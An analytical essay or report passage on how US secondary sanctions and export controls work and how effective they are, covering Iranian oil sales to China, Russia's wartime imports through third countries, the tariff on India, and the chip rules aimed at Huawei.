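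The 2021 rules draw on the EU's blocking statute. If a foreign measure stops a Chinese company from doing normal business with a third country, the company must tell the ministry within 30 days. Several government departments then assess whether the measure is an "unjustified extra-territorial application" of foreign law, considering international law, China's sovereignty and security, and the harm to Chinese companies. If they decide it is, the ministry can forbid compliance. The rules do not cover sanctions that China has a treaty obligation to enforce, such as those of the UN Security Council.

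A company that cannot risk disobeying the United States may ask for an exemption, and the ministry should normally decide within 30 days. A Chinese company that loses money because someone else complied with a blocked measure can sue for compensation in a Chinese court.

Suppose a European bank has a branch in Shanghai that serves Hengli. Before the order, closing the account was the safe choice. Now Hengli can sue if the branch closes the account because the head office fears the Treasury, while the whole bank risks losing its correspondent accounts in New York if the branch keeps it open.

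The order protects only five named refineries, not the Iranian oil trade as a whole, so a bank can probably still turn away any other refinery. It may also be able to drop one of the five if it can show a commercial reason, although Chinese courts might be sceptical, as the EU's Court of Justice was in the Telekom Deutschland case.

China can enforce its rules more easily than the EU could, because the state controls the largest banks and can instruct them directly, but it may not want to. Hussein reports that China's major companies and banks still comply with US sanctions because they are exposed to the American financial system. The exemption procedure would let the ministry allow a large bank to stop serving Hengli without withdrawing the order. The order might then mainly restrain foreign companies and smaller Chinese ones.

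### Operation Economic Outcast

China's order did not stop the listings. Bloomberg's *US Sanctions More Entities, Individuals Over Iran Oil Sales* (2026) reported that the Treasury had sanctioned another 12 companies and people over sales of Iranian oil to China, days before President Trump was due to meet President Xi Jinping. In June, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum meant to end the war, and the United States temporarily lifted its oil sanctions, according to a Shenzhen government trade bulletin of 29 June. The deal broke down in July.

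Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a new campaign, Operation Economic Outcast, on 24 August. The Treasury began by listing nearly 60 companies, people and ships, by Orrick's count. It also threatened to sanction foreigners operating in five more sectors of Iran's economy, including shipping, aviation and gold, and suspended permissions for personal remittances and academic exchanges. Bessent said that every country had a timeline for ending activities the United States had identified, and that every branch of Iran's Bank Melli had to shut.

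A week after these strong words, Debevoise observed that the United States had announced "only limited new sanctions". The firm thought the campaign relied mostly on diplomatic pressure and the threat of further sanctions. Bessent had promised a major announcement of sanctions on a financial institution by the end of the first week. On 28 August, the Treasury instead published its proposal to cut off Banque Misr's Emirati branches, with comments due by 1 October.

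The United States penalised other foreign banks over the next two months:

| Date in 2026 | Bank | American measure |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August | Banque Misr's five branches in the United Arab Emirates | Proposal to close correspondent accounts |
| 4 September | Golden Global Bank, Turkey | SDN listing |
| September | VTB Bank, Russia | SDN listing |
| October | A bank in Iraq | Sanctions |

The Turkish case is the most closely connected to Chinese oil purchases. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Severs Iranian Regime’s Financial Lifelines in Türkiye* alleges that Golden Global was set up to move oil revenue from China to Turkey, where money changers could turn it into cash and gold. Such a bank is an attractive target because the Treasury can make it harder for Iran to use its money without punishing anyone in China.

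But Golden Global was also an easy target. *US sanctions Turkish bank, two subsidiaries in latest pressure on Iran* (Shakil, Lawder and Shalal, 2026) described it as a small investment bank, and the Treasury accused it of handling tens of millions of dollars for the Qods Force, the Revolutionary Guard's foreign arm. The Treasury linked much more, $1.8 billion, to Banque Misr's branches, but over two and a half years in which Iran probably sold more than $60 billion of oil.

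The U.S. Treasury's *Operation Economic Outcast Sanctions Major Bank Helping Iran Evade Sanctions* accuses VTB, which is far larger than Golden Global, of helping Iran evade sanctions. But the United States had already blocked VTB in February 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine, so the new listing probably had little effect on it.

IANS's *US sanctions Hong Kong, Dubai-linked networks in fresh Iran squeeze* (2026) names a bank in Iraq, a Dubai-based oil intermediary and a Hong Kong front company. Xinhua's *U.S. imposes sanctions on shadow banking networks linked to Iran* (2026) reports that the Treasury sanctioned more than two dozen exchange houses, front companies and key staff in November. Xinhua's *U.S. imposes new Iran-related sanctions* (2026) describes another round on 8 December, against dozens of people, companies and ships in a network that had carried hundreds of millions of dollars'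 worth of Iranian oil.

None of the banks in these announcements was a large Chinese one, although the United States sanctioned dozens of people and companies in China and Hong Kong in August. According to Free Press Journal's *US Sanctions China, Hong Kong Firms In Fresh Iran Crackdown*, the United States left out the major banks to avoid a wider economic and diplomatic confrontation.

### Separating the sanctions from the blockade

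Iran's oil exports collapsed in the second half of 2026, mostly because of the US naval blockade rather than the new sanctions campaign, Operation Economic Outcast. The United States first imposed the blockade in April. Trump announced in June that there would be "no further Naval Blockade" (Shalvey, 2026, *Iran live updates*), but the United States reimposed it on 13 July, six weeks before the sanctions campaign began.

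| Period | American measures | Iran's oil exports |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Sanctions | Less than 0.4 million barrels a day |
| 2025 | Sanctions, including the first four refineries | About 1.4 million barrels a day to China |
| Early 2026, before the blockade | Sanctions | About 2 million barrels a day |
| 24 August to 20 November 2026 | Wider sanctions and the blockade | None loaded onto ships, according to the Treasury |

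The early 2026 figure comes from the economist Robin Brooks, and the last row comes from the U.S. Treasury's *Operation Economic Outcast Targets Corrupt Regime Insiders Exploiting Iran’s Oil Sector*. The estimates use different methods, so small differences between them mean little. But exports were clearly much higher in early 2026 than in 2020, even though the United States had by then sanctioned four of the refineries that bought the oil.

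Prices also help separate the effects of sanctions from those of the blockade. Sanctions should make Iranian oil cheaper because frightened buyers demand a bigger discount, while a blockade should make it more expensive because willing buyers have less oil to buy. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Iranian oil offers to Chinese buyers fall as US blockade bites*, found that sellers were offering Chinese buyers fewer cargoes in August and that prices had jumped. Their trade sources said that buyers had already taken the oil on ships when the blockade resumed. This pattern fits a supply shortage. Sanctions on tankers can also restrict supply, but the United States had been sanctioning tankers for years without stopping the trade.

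Accounts differ on how far China's purchases had fallen by late August. Gnana (2026), in *China’s Iranian oil imports nearly halve since war*, reported a steep decline, while Press TV's *Iran’s oil sales to China hold steady despite US economic war* (2026) claimed that sales had been largely steady that year. Press TV is Iranian state television and had an obvious interest in reporting steady sales. Cargoes already at sea could also have kept deliveries up for a while after Iran stopped loading new ones.

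Three months later, Brooks (2026), in *The US Blockade of Iran Holds*, dismissed rumours that Iran was getting meaningful amounts of oil past the blockade. He pointed out that China's total crude imports were two million barrels a day below their pre-war level, exactly the amount Iran used to export. The match is less conclusive than he suggests, because not all of Iran's oil went to China and the war also disrupted other Gulf producers' shipments. IranOilGas Network's *Iran-China oil trade under pressure from weak demand and U.S. blockade* also attributes the pressure on Iranian sales partly to weaker Chinese demand. Brooks's conclusion is still probably right, since it agrees with the Treasury's account and with what traders were saying in August.

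In early December, Trump put Iran's losses from the blockade at more than $30 billion, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump*. The blockade had been in force for a total of roughly seven months. At two million barrels a day, that is about 420 million barrels, so his estimate implies a plausible price of about $70 a barrel. His estimate may still be too high, because Iran kept selling oil already at sea. Even half that amount would be several times the roughly $2 billion a year that the refinery listings might have cost Iran through wider discounts.

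The blockade had not produced a settlement either. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported on 7 December that talks were stalled and that the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than early in the war. Iran still claimed to control the Strait of Hormuz and claimed responsibility for attacks on ships passing through it. Brooks thought the blockade's effect had peaked, because after the Republicans' losses in the November midterm elections Iran's leaders believed they only had to hold out until January.

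### Should the United States have punished the large banks?

Some supporters of sanctions argue that the United States never seriously tried to enforce them on China. It gave China exceptions from 2012 and again in 2018, listed no "teapot" refinery until 2025, and sent letters to Chinese banks but did not penalise the large ones. In *What If China Doesn't Play Ball?*, American sanctions experts told Raufoglu that Operation Economic Outcast could be effective, but only if the United States acted on its threats.

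The simple formula given earlier supports them. A large Chinese bank that earns $1 billion a year from its American business and $10 million from refineries that buy Iranian oil should drop the refineries if keeping them carries more than a 1 percent risk of losing the American business. The United States might therefore need to punish only one medium-sized bank to make the others take the threat seriously.

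The opposing view is that punishing a large Chinese bank would do the United States more harm than good. The world's four biggest banks by assets are all Chinese, and they finance much of China's foreign trade. If one of them lost its American accounts, many American importers would struggle to pay their suppliers, and the bank might be unable to repay its dollar debts. China could also retaliate, for example by restricting rare earths again. And if the penalty stopped the oil trade, the world would lose well over a million barrels a day. The United States was reluctant to accept such a loss when it issued its waiver for Iranian oil in the spring of 2026.

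Experience with a tanker fleet, which would be much easier to do without than a major bank, supports this view. In September 2019, the Treasury sanctioned two subsidiaries of COSCO, a Chinese state shipping company, for carrying Iranian oil. Oil companies around the world stopped hiring COSCO's tankers, and the cost of hiring the largest tankers rose several-fold within weeks. The Treasury lifted the sanctions on the main tanker subsidiary four months later.

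The gain might also be small. Large banks probably handle little Iranian oil money, because small banks have taken over that business. If the United States punished a mid-sized bank as an example, the remaining payments could move to a bank with no American accounts, as they once moved to Kunlun.

The first view is right that the United States was slow to act and never tested its strongest threat. But trade volumes after the 2025 listings suggest that it could not stop the trade by punishing refineries alone. Large banks could add to that pressure mainly through their loans to companies such as Hengli, which need more credit than small lenders can easily provide.

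The 1 percent calculation also assumes that a bank decides for itself whether to keep lending to Hengli. After the order of 2 May, the Chinese government could tell a state bank to keep lending, and the United States would then be threatening the government as much as the bank. While the blockade lasts, Hengli can buy almost no new Iranian oil, so neither government has to find out what the other would do.

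## Russia since 2022: exemptions for states that join and penalties for banks that do not

When Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, many allies of the United States also wanted to restrict trade, support it had lacked against Iran since 2018. The United States exempted these allies from its new export rules if they adopted similar rules of their own. China, India and Turkey did not adopt such rules, and almost two years later the United States began threatening to penalize the banks that handled their trade with Russia.

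### The Russia rule and its exemption

On the day of the invasion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out new controls in *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022), including two versions of the foreign direct product rule. One covered listed technology, from electronics to aircraft parts, that was made abroad with American technology, software or equipment and was going to anyone in Russia. The other covered almost everything except food and medicine, but only for named military buyers. BIS would refuse most licence applications. It soon extended the rules to Belarus.

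Neither rule applied to exports from countries that had committed to "substantially similar" controls. The first list had 32 countries: the 27 EU members, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and New Zealand. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 746* (2024), South Korea joined in March 2022, followed by Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland in April and Taiwan in February 2023, which brought the total to 38.

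Suppose a Korean company wants to sell network equipment to a Russian telephone operator. Unless South Korea is on the list, the company needs an American licence, which it will probably not get. If the country is listed, the company needs only the permission of its own government, which may also refuse. But by joining, South Korea regains control over its own exporters, who no longer have to work out whether a machine in their factory brings a product under American law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions Excluded Countries* (2022) describes a smaller benefit, under which some less sensitive American parts no longer count towards the de minimis limit when the finished product is exported from a listed country.

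The EU, Britain and Japan would probably have restricted exports anyway, so South Korea is better evidence that the exemption changed a government's behaviour. *S.Korea exempt from US export control list on Russia* (Lee, 2022) reports that South Korea was missing from the first list of exempt countries, sent its trade minister to Washington, and won an exemption within about a week. In return, it agreed to blacklist 49 Russian organisations and require permits for more goods. Korean electronics and car makers, which sold a lot in Russia, were relieved, although Samsung suspended its shipments there days later.

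Countries received the exemption for committing to export controls, but South Korea and Taiwan still reported meaningful exports of war-critical goods to Russia until early 2023, according to *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026). *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the lists of banned products also varied substantially between countries. Even so, the arrangement avoided a quarrel like the one over the Soviet pipeline, and the United States later offered similar exemptions to countries that make chip tools.

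### Chips, machine tools and rerouting

The EU, the United States, Britain and Japan keep a common list of 50 types of goods that Russia's weapons industry needs most. An edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) found that the value of Russia's imports of these goods had fallen by more than half for an extended period. China's share of them rose from 25–30 percent before the war to about 75 percent. Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock work at the Kyiv School of Economics, which has an interest in the success of sanctions, but they rely on other countries' customs data and acknowledge that these undercount the trade. The United Arab Emirates, for example, publishes no product-level figures.

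The results differ a lot between goods. Before the war, Russia bought most of its sensitive chips from the Netherlands, about $20 million a month in 2021. Those purchases rose to $63 million in December, apparently to build a stockpile. Hong Kong then became the largest source, but its sales barely replaced the Dutch sales alone, and many of its chips were probably Western chips resold at a markup. But China could offer its own computer-controlled machine tools, and Russia now imports more such tools overall than it did before the war.

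Egorov and colleagues compared Russia's imports of banned goods with its imports of other goods, before and after the invasion, to separate the effect of export bans from other effects of the war. They used customs records up to December 2023. Imports of banned goods from the countries that had banned them fell by 55 percent relative to imports that were still legal. But imports of the same products from friendlier countries such as China and Turkey rose by nearly 150 percent. Counting all sources, imports of sanctioned products fell by 27 percent, so rerouting made up for about half of the direct loss.

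About two-thirds of the increase from friendlier countries consisted of goods originally made in the countries that had banned them. Backfilling by local manufacturers was much smaller. A Hong Kong trader that resells a controlled American chip to Russia breaks US law, but that may not matter much to a company newly set up for the purpose. Some goods did not need a foreign buyer. *Economic Sanctions and Intermediated Trade* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2025) describes shipments that left the EU for countries beyond Russia, were routed through Russia and never arrived. These made up around half of the EU's "abnormal" exports. Chips and other war-critical goods seem to have taken other routes. Risinger and Hilgenstock found little evidence that the makers of these goods diverted them through Russia's customs union on a large scale.

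The bans still reduced the revenue of Russian firms that had relied on the banned goods by about 14 percent compared with similar firms, and by about 20 percent for those in science and technology. These estimates measure the combined effect of export bans by 35 countries. Nobody has isolated what the foreign direct product rule added.

Exposure to Western markets strongly affected whether firms in neutral countries complied with sanctions. *Trading around Geopolitics* (Corsetti, Demir and Javorcik, 2026) compared Turkey's exports to Russia with its exports elsewhere from January 2021 to December 2023, leaving out re-exported goods. Exports to Russia rose by about 33 percent relative to the others, and more than 8,000 Turkish firms started selling there. But sales to Russia by Turkish subsidiaries of Western companies fell by about $0.4 billion a year, while those of all other firms rose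 by $3.3 billion. *To Comply or Not to Comply* found more broadly that firms in neutral countries complied more if they sold more to the countries imposing sanctions.

### Executive Order 14114

The 8,000 new exporters had little to lose in the United States, but most of them needed banks that had more to lose there. There was already some evidence that pressure on banks could reduce trade that export bans could not. Jiao and Wei, in *Financial Sanctions and Russian Trade*, found that Western trade bans did not reduce Russia's trade with non-Western countries and pushed trade towards China and India. They also found that cutting Russian banks off from Swift, together with the departure of Western banks, did reduce that trade, although firms weakened the effect by switching to the yuan.

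On 22 December 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which lets the Treasury penalise foreign banks that serve Russia's military industry, even if they do so unknowingly. Orrick's *US Authorizes Sanctions on Foreign Financial Institutions That Support Russia Industrial Base* (2024) called this a departure from other secondary sanctions.

Suppose a Turkish bank handles a $3 million payment for industrial bearings, and the Russian buyer turns out to supply a missile factory. Under the Iran rules, the bank could argue that it neither knew nor should have known. That argument does not rule out a penalty under the Russia order, though it might still help, because the managers' awareness is one factor the Treasury weighs in deciding whether a transaction was significant. Few banks would want to depend on that. According to Cleary Gottlieb, the Treasury advised banks to send questionnaires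 to customers who export sensitive goods and to obtain written assurances. For a small customer, this paperwork could easily cost more than the account earned.

At first, a foreign bank could limit its risk by avoiding the customers the order covered. Koning (2024) put these at around 1,200 Russian people and organisations and noted that foreign banks could still serve other Russians, even those under ordinary American sanctions. The Treasury removed most of this freedom in June 2024 by redefining Russia's military industry to include everyone blocked under the main Russia sanctions order, roughly 4,500 names, including the large banks Sberbank and VTB. A Chinese bank could then be penalised for handling a payment for shoes if the Russian buyer used Sberbank.

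### What the banks did

Large banks reacted quickly. The Bank of Finland's *BOFIT Weekly Review 20/2024* (2024) collected reports that, by the spring of 2024, three large state-owned Chinese banks were refusing payments from sanctioned Russian firms, and banks were asking both buyers and sellers for extensive documents. Some banks, including ICBC, also stopped accepting certain payments in yuan. A source told Daily Sabah that machinery exports from Turkey had stopped "simply because of the similarity with military equipment". Banks in the United Arab Emirates and Central Asia also delayed or refused payments.

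Turkey's total exports to Russia fell by 28.3 percent in the first half of 2024, according to Economichna Pravda's *Türkiye's exports to Russia have fallen by almost 30%* (2024). Exports of goods with possible military uses fell further, by 40 percent in the first quarter, according to Mind.ua's *Threat of secondary US sanctions cuts off Russia's foreign trade*, which cites the Financial Times. The 40 percent figure includes shipments to Russia's neighbours, so rerouting through those countries does not explain the decline.

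In 2023, India sold Russia $1 million to $10 million a month of electronic components, navigation equipment and similar goods. Risinger and colleagues report that these sales reached $69 million in June 2024. In July, the US deputy Treasury secretary, Wally Adeyemo, reportedly sent India's banking association a letter containing a thinly veiled threat. Sales still rose to $137 million in August, perhaps because buyers had already paid, but fell to $7 million in September.

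| Exports to Russia | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey, all goods, January to June | About $5.8 billion (2023) | $4.16 billion (2024) |
| Turkey, dual-use goods, January to March, including Russia's neighbours | About $155 million (2023) | $93 million (2024) |
| India, electronic components and similar goods, per month | $137 million (August 2024) | $7 million (September 2024) |
| Malaysia, bearings, optical parts and similar goods, per month | $20 million (August 2024) | Less than $1 million (most of 2025) |

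These are simple before-and-after figures. The two studies with comparison groups end in December 2023, the month Biden signed the order, so they measure the trade it was meant to stop rather than its effect. Other things also changed in 2024. Re:Russia (2024) noted that Russia's imports tended to follow the rouble's exchange rate. But EconPol (2024) found that imports fell despite strong demand and a rouble that had risen in real terms since late 2023, which points to payment problems. The Indian figures are even harder to explain by exchange rates, though Risinger and colleagues also give some weight to Russian and Indian efforts to balance their trade.

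The decline may have cancelled most of Turkey's wartime export boom. A 33 percent rise followed by a 28.3 percent fall leaves exports at about 95 percent of their starting level (1.33 × 0.717). This is a rough guide, because the rise is measured relative to Turkey's other markets and excludes re-exports.

### How payments recovered

China's exports to Russia fell by only just over 1 percent in the first half of 2024, The Moscow Times (2024) reported, and banking sources said that payments in "priority areas" still went through smoothly. Russia's imports from all countries were about 8 percent lower in the first eight months of 2024 than a year earlier. In the last quarter, they were 5 percent higher than a year before, according to the Gaidar Institute (2025) in Moscow.

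Companies had found other ways to pay. Some sent money through third countries. Others used small regional Chinese banks with few American customers, or agents who collected many payments and took a commission. OSW, a research institute in Warsaw, found that payment interruptions usually lasted a few months, until firms arranged a new method, and that small and medium-sized Russian companies suffered most (bne IntelliNews' *US financial sanctions on Russia are working, but yet to affect trade*). Some Chinese goods may also have reached Russia indirectly. B4Ukraine, a campaign group, points to a surge in China's exports to Kazakhstan as its direct sales to Russia levelled off.

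As in Iran's oil sales to China, large banks left the trade and small ones took over. The United States did little to punish the small ones. It put VTB's Shanghai branch on its sanctions list in June 2024, but that branch was part of a Russian bank. The clearest penalty on a non-Russian bank came in January 2025, more than a year after the order, when the Treasury blocked Keremet Bank in Kyrgyzstan, which it accused of helping a Russian state bank evade sanctions. CEPA, a research institute in Washington, later said new American listings had slowed to "an inconsistent trickle, at best".

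In July 2025, the EU itself banned transactions with two of the regional banks, small lenders in Heihe and Suifenhe, Chinese towns on the Russian border. China responded the next month by sanctioning two Lithuanian banks.

Workarounds raise Russia's costs. It certainly pays China more than other buyers do, but estimates of the markup vary widely. Risinger and Hilgenstock calculate that the markup on war-critical goods reached about 300 percent in 2025, so Russia paid about four times as much as China's other customers. The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025) reports a Bank of Finland study that found prices of controlled Chinese goods rose 87 percent for Russia between 2021 and 2024 and 9 percent for other buyers. Those increases would imply a markup of only about 72 percent (1.87/1.09) if everyone had paid the same price in 2021, but Russia already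 paid more then, which explains part of the gap between the two estimates.

It is unclear how much the threat to banks added. Risinger and Hilgenstock found no immediate rise in the markup after December 2023. The markup had doubled earlier in 2023, when China began selling much larger quantities, and it kept growing as Russia became more dependent on Chinese suppliers. Sellers with no serious competitors can charge high prices even if their banks are not worried about sanctions.

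### A tariff on India

India bought little Russian oil before 2022 and became one of the largest buyers after Europe stopped buying it. On 6 August 2025, President Trump ordered an additional 25 percent tariff on many Indian goods because of these purchases. It took effect on 27 August and raised the total tariff on those goods to 50 percent. China, another very large buyer, faced no such tariff.

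Unlike penalising a firm, penalising a country in this way imposes costs on people who may have nothing to do with the forbidden trade. An Indian clothing maker that sells to American shops bears the penalty for other firms' oil purchases and cannot avoid it by changing its own behaviour. A refinery that sells its fuel in India, Europe and Africa is barely affected. If Russian oil is $3 a barrel cheaper than the alternatives, Indian refiners buying 1.5 million barrels a day save about $1.6 billion a year, and they have no reason to give that up unless their government makes them.

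A tariff has an advantage over a bank penalty because it still applies to a country if its purchases of Russian oil move from a large refinery to a small one with no American business. But American importers pay the tariff at the border, and the United States may need that country's government for other purposes.

India called the tariff unfair and unjustified and kept buying Russian crude. Its imports fell by 11 percent from July to August 2025, to 1.5 million barrels a day, still 45 percent of Russia's seaborne exports, according to the FREE Network. Refiners had ordered most of that oil before the tariff began, so the August figures are weak evidence of its effect. In October, the United States put Russia's two biggest oil companies, Rosneft and Lukoil, on the SDN list. Reliance, India's largest private refiner, then stopped importing Russian crude for the refinery that makes its fuel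 exports. Reliance sells fuel and raises money abroad, so the threat to firms that dealt with Rosneft probably influenced it more than a tariff on Indian exports such as clothing and shrimp.

Turkey faced no tariff over Russian oil, but its imports of Russian goods also fell, by 22.8 percent in January–April 2026 compared with a year earlier. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Ankara Is Cutting Back on russian Imports at a Record Pace* (2026) attributes the drop to American and European pressure on Turkish banks and shippers. Ukraine has an interest in that explanation, but it is consistent with how Turkish banks behaved earlier.

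Trump removed the additional tariff on Indian goods, effective 7 February 2026, as part of a trade deal. His order stated that India had committed to stop importing Russian oil, but the Indian government did not publicly confirm this. He also directed officials to monitor whether India resumed the imports and to advise on bringing the tariff back.

That threat lost its legal basis within two weeks. On 20 February, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the US Supreme Court ruled six to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorise tariffs. The tariff on India, which had already ended, rested on that law, so the ruling stopped the president from using the same power to reimpose it and gave importers grounds to reclaim what they had paid. Other laws allow tariffs, but they generally require an investigation first or limit the tariff's rate and duration.

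The ruling did not affect the president's power under IEEPA to block property and restrict bank accounts, so the Treasury could still threaten Indian refiners and their banks. The war with Iran began a week later and made Russian oil harder to do without. KSE Institute's *Sanctions and the Russian Economy* (2026) concluded in August that the disruption to energy supplies had prevented tougher measures against Russia's exports.

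## Huawei since 2019: cutting one company off from foreign chipmakers

The United States based its 2022 export rule for Russia on a 2020 rule written for a single company, Huawei. Huawei, based in Shenzhen, was then the world's largest maker of telecoms network equipment and the second-largest maker of smartphones, after Samsung. Its subsidiary HiSilicon designed advanced chips but had no factory that could make them, so Huawei ordered most of them from the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest contract chipmaker.

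### Why the 2019 listing was not enough

In May 2019, BIS put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List, and added another 46 affiliates in August. The grounds included a US indictment that accused Huawei of breaking sanctions on Iran and obstructing justice.

American companies now needed a licence to sell Huawei almost anything. Google, for example, could no longer supply its apps for new Huawei phones. Foreign companies needed a licence mainly when their goods exceeded the de minimis limit for American parts. An older foreign direct product rule also applied, but only to goods that were themselves controlled for national security or military reasons. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Introduces Significant Restrictions on Huawei* (2020) explains that foreign manufacturers could use controlled American equipment and still sell most of what they made free of US export controls.

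TSMC's phone processors contained almost no American parts, so an American chipmaker could lose Huawei as a customer while TSMC kept it. A year after the listing, the U.S. Department of Commerce accused Huawei in *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List* (2020) of undermining US policy by having overseas factories make its chips on American equipment. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said Huawei had stepped up an "indigenization effort", so its search for substitutes had begun before the new rule.

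### The rule of May 2020 and the gap it left

The new rule took effect on 15 May 2020. It added footnote 1 to the Entity List and attached it to Huawei and its listed affiliates. The text in the Federal Register (2020) has two clauses.

Under the first clause, if Huawei used specified American software to design a chip, the design came under US export control, and a foreign company needed a licence to send it to Huawei.

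The second clause, which covered the chips, did more damage. It applied when a factory used essential equipment derived from American technology to make a chip to a Huawei design, whether or not the design was under US control. The manufacturer needed a licence if it knew the chip was going to Huawei. No large contract chipmaker could do without American equipment, so the clause closed the gap that the 2019 listing had left.

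But the clause covered only chips that Huawei had designed. If TSMC made a phone processor for MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, on the same production line, MediaTek could sell it to Huawei without a licence. Companies whose chips were already under US control would lose those sales to MediaTek, the kind of backfilling the rule was meant to prevent.

BIS widened the rule on 17 August. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) made three changes to it:

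- It removed the condition that Huawei had designed the chip, which brought in MediaTek's processor. This also settled what to do about chips that several companies had designed together.
- It covered any chip that would go into a part or product that Huawei made, bought or ordered. A supplier could no longer build the chip into a camera module and sell Huawei the module.
- It covered any deal in which Huawei took part, even as a buyer or intermediary for somebody else.

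White & Case's *BIS Issues Rules on the Scope of Entity List Restrictions* quotes the State Department's aim of stopping the supply of "off-the-shelf" chips made with American tools.

| Rule | Foreign-made chips it covered | What Huawei could still buy without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Mainly those with more than 25 percent controlled American content | Its own designs, made in foreign factories |
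| May 2020 | Huawei's own designs, made with American equipment | Other companies' ready-made chips |
| August 2020 | Any chip made with the specified American technology or equipment | Chips made without that technology or equipment |

An industry association asked BIS to exempt chips several generations old, which were widely available and mattered less for security. BIS refused, so the rule later applied even to Bosch's ordinary sensors.

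### Why TSMC complied

TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei soon after the May rule. The rule let factories finish chips they had already started if they shipped them by 14 September 2020. In July, TSMC told investors it did not plan to ship to Huawei after that date, and its deliveries ended in mid-September.

The simple formula shows why TSMC gave in so quickly. Huawei provided roughly 14 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2019, and North American customers about 60 percent. If TSMC risked losing only its North American customers, it should have complied once it thought the chance of punishment was above 23 percent (14/60). But its factories also needed machines and spare parts from American companies such as Applied Materials, so a place on the Entity List could eventually have stopped production for all its customers. If all its other revenue was at stake, the threshold falls to 16 percent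 (14/86).

Even that figure is too high, because TSMC did not expect to lose the full 14 percent. Apple, AMD and others wanted the factory space that Huawei gave up, and TSMC's revenue rose by about 31 percent in dollars in 2020. If TSMC expected a lasting loss of only 3 percent of revenue, a 4 percent chance of punishment was enough to deter it from supplying Huawei.

Unlike France's government in the Soviet pipeline dispute, Taiwan's government did not press its company, TSMC, to resist the US restrictions. Taiwan depends on the United States for arms and did not want to protect sales to a large Chinese company.

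### What Huawei lost

Huawei had prepared for a cut-off. Its inventories grew by 73 percent in 2019, to 167 billion yuan, and it rushed through orders before the September deadline. The stockpile delayed the damage, and revenue still rose a little in 2020.

The damage then was mostly in smartphones. In the second quarter of 2020, Huawei briefly became the world's largest smartphone seller, with about 20 percent of the market, helped by China's early recovery from the pandemic. In 2021 its share was about 3 percent. The chip rule caused only part of the decline, since overseas buyers had been leaving since 2019, when Huawei's new phones lost Google's apps because of the original listing.

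| Year | Huawei's revenue (billion yuan) |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 859 |
| 2020 | 891 |
| 2021 | 637 |
| 2022 | 642 |
| 2023 | 704 |
| 2024 | 862 |
| 2025 | About 880 |

Huawei's revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021, and the consumer business accounted for more than nine-tenths of the fall. Part of the fall came from the sale of Honor, Huawei's cheaper phone brand, in November 2020. The sale was a result of the rule, because Huawei sold Honor to let the brand buy chips again. It also shows a limit of the rule, because a business Huawei built went on making phones with American technology under new owners.

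By 2025, new phones, car technology and computing equipment had helped bring Huawei's revenue almost back to its 2020 level. Huawei was again one of the largest phone sellers in China, though it sold far fewer phones abroad than before. It had grown by 19 percent in 2019 but then went five years without overall growth. It kept spending heavily on research, about 180 billion yuan in 2024, or a fifth of its revenue.

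### The sales that Washington allowed

The United States never cut Huawei off completely. It applied a presumption of denial to most licence applications, but the August rule provided for case-by-case review of chips that supported only 4G or older networks. Qualcomm received a licence for 4G phone chips in late 2020, and Intel could sell processors for Huawei's laptops.

Between November 2020 and April 2021, the US government approved 113 licences for Huawei's suppliers, worth up to $61 billion, according to figures released by a congressional committee. Actual sales were much smaller, because a licence usually lasts four years and companies rarely use all of it. Still, the licences kept Huawei in the phone business. Its flagship phones of 2021 and 2022 ran on Qualcomm chips without 5G, which made them hard to sell against 5G rivals.

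The licences let American suppliers keep some income and gave Huawei a little less reason to replace them. BIS revoked Intel's and Qualcomm's licences in May 2024, after Huawei had regained a phone processor of its own.

### Penalties for suppliers

When the August rule took effect, three companies made most of the world's hard disk drives. Two stopped selling to Huawei. The third, Seagate, which is run from California but makes its drives largely in Asia, took over their share. Between August 2020 and September 2021, it sold Huawei more than 7.4 million drives for about $1.1 billion.

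Seagate argued that the rule did not cover its drives. BIS disagreed, because Seagate's factories used controlled equipment, including lasers that inspect the disks' surfaces. In April 2023, Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over five years, the largest stand-alone administrative penalty BIS had ever imposed. BIS said the penalty was more than twice Seagate's profit on the sales. If it had been exactly twice the profit, a company that expected no other punishment could have expected to profit from breaking the rule whenever the chance of being caught was below 50 percent. The larger threat was a ban on receiving American goods and technology, which BIS suspended on condition that Seagate complied.

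Bosch's penalty was half the value of the sales at issue, compared with about 27 percent for Seagate. Morales (2026), in *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*, reported that the sales ran from 2020 to 2024. But Bosch cooperated, and Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy* describes it as the first company to avoid criminal prosecution under a new Justice Department policy.

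The most serious known breach involved TSMC. In October 2024, the Canadian company TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend processors, which train and run AI models, and found a TSMC-made die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. TSMC, which had made matching dies for the Chinese chip designer Sophgo, stopped supplying it and informed the US government. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

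The Washington research institute CSIS reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies and that all of them had reached Huawei. The August 2020 rule covered such chips, but only if the manufacturer knew, or had good reason to suspect, where they were going. The main legal question in the case is whether TSMC should have recognised that an AI processor ordered by a little-known customer was Huawei's.

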